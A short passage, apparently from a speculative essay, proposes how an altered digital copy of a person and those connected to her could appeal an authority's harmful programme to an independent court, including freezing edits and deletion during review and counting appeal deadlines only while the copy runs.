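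The altered copy, her siblings, the reviewer and her brother should all be able to appeal to a court that the authority does not control. The court could order payment, repair or an end to the programme, and no one should delete or edit the copy while it decides. The court could not repeat the trial to check the authority's results, because that might injure more people, so it would depend heavily on the records. Any time limit on appeals should count only the time the copy is running, or the authority could defeat her appeal by pausing her until the limit expired. While she is paused, her guardian should be able to appeal for her.
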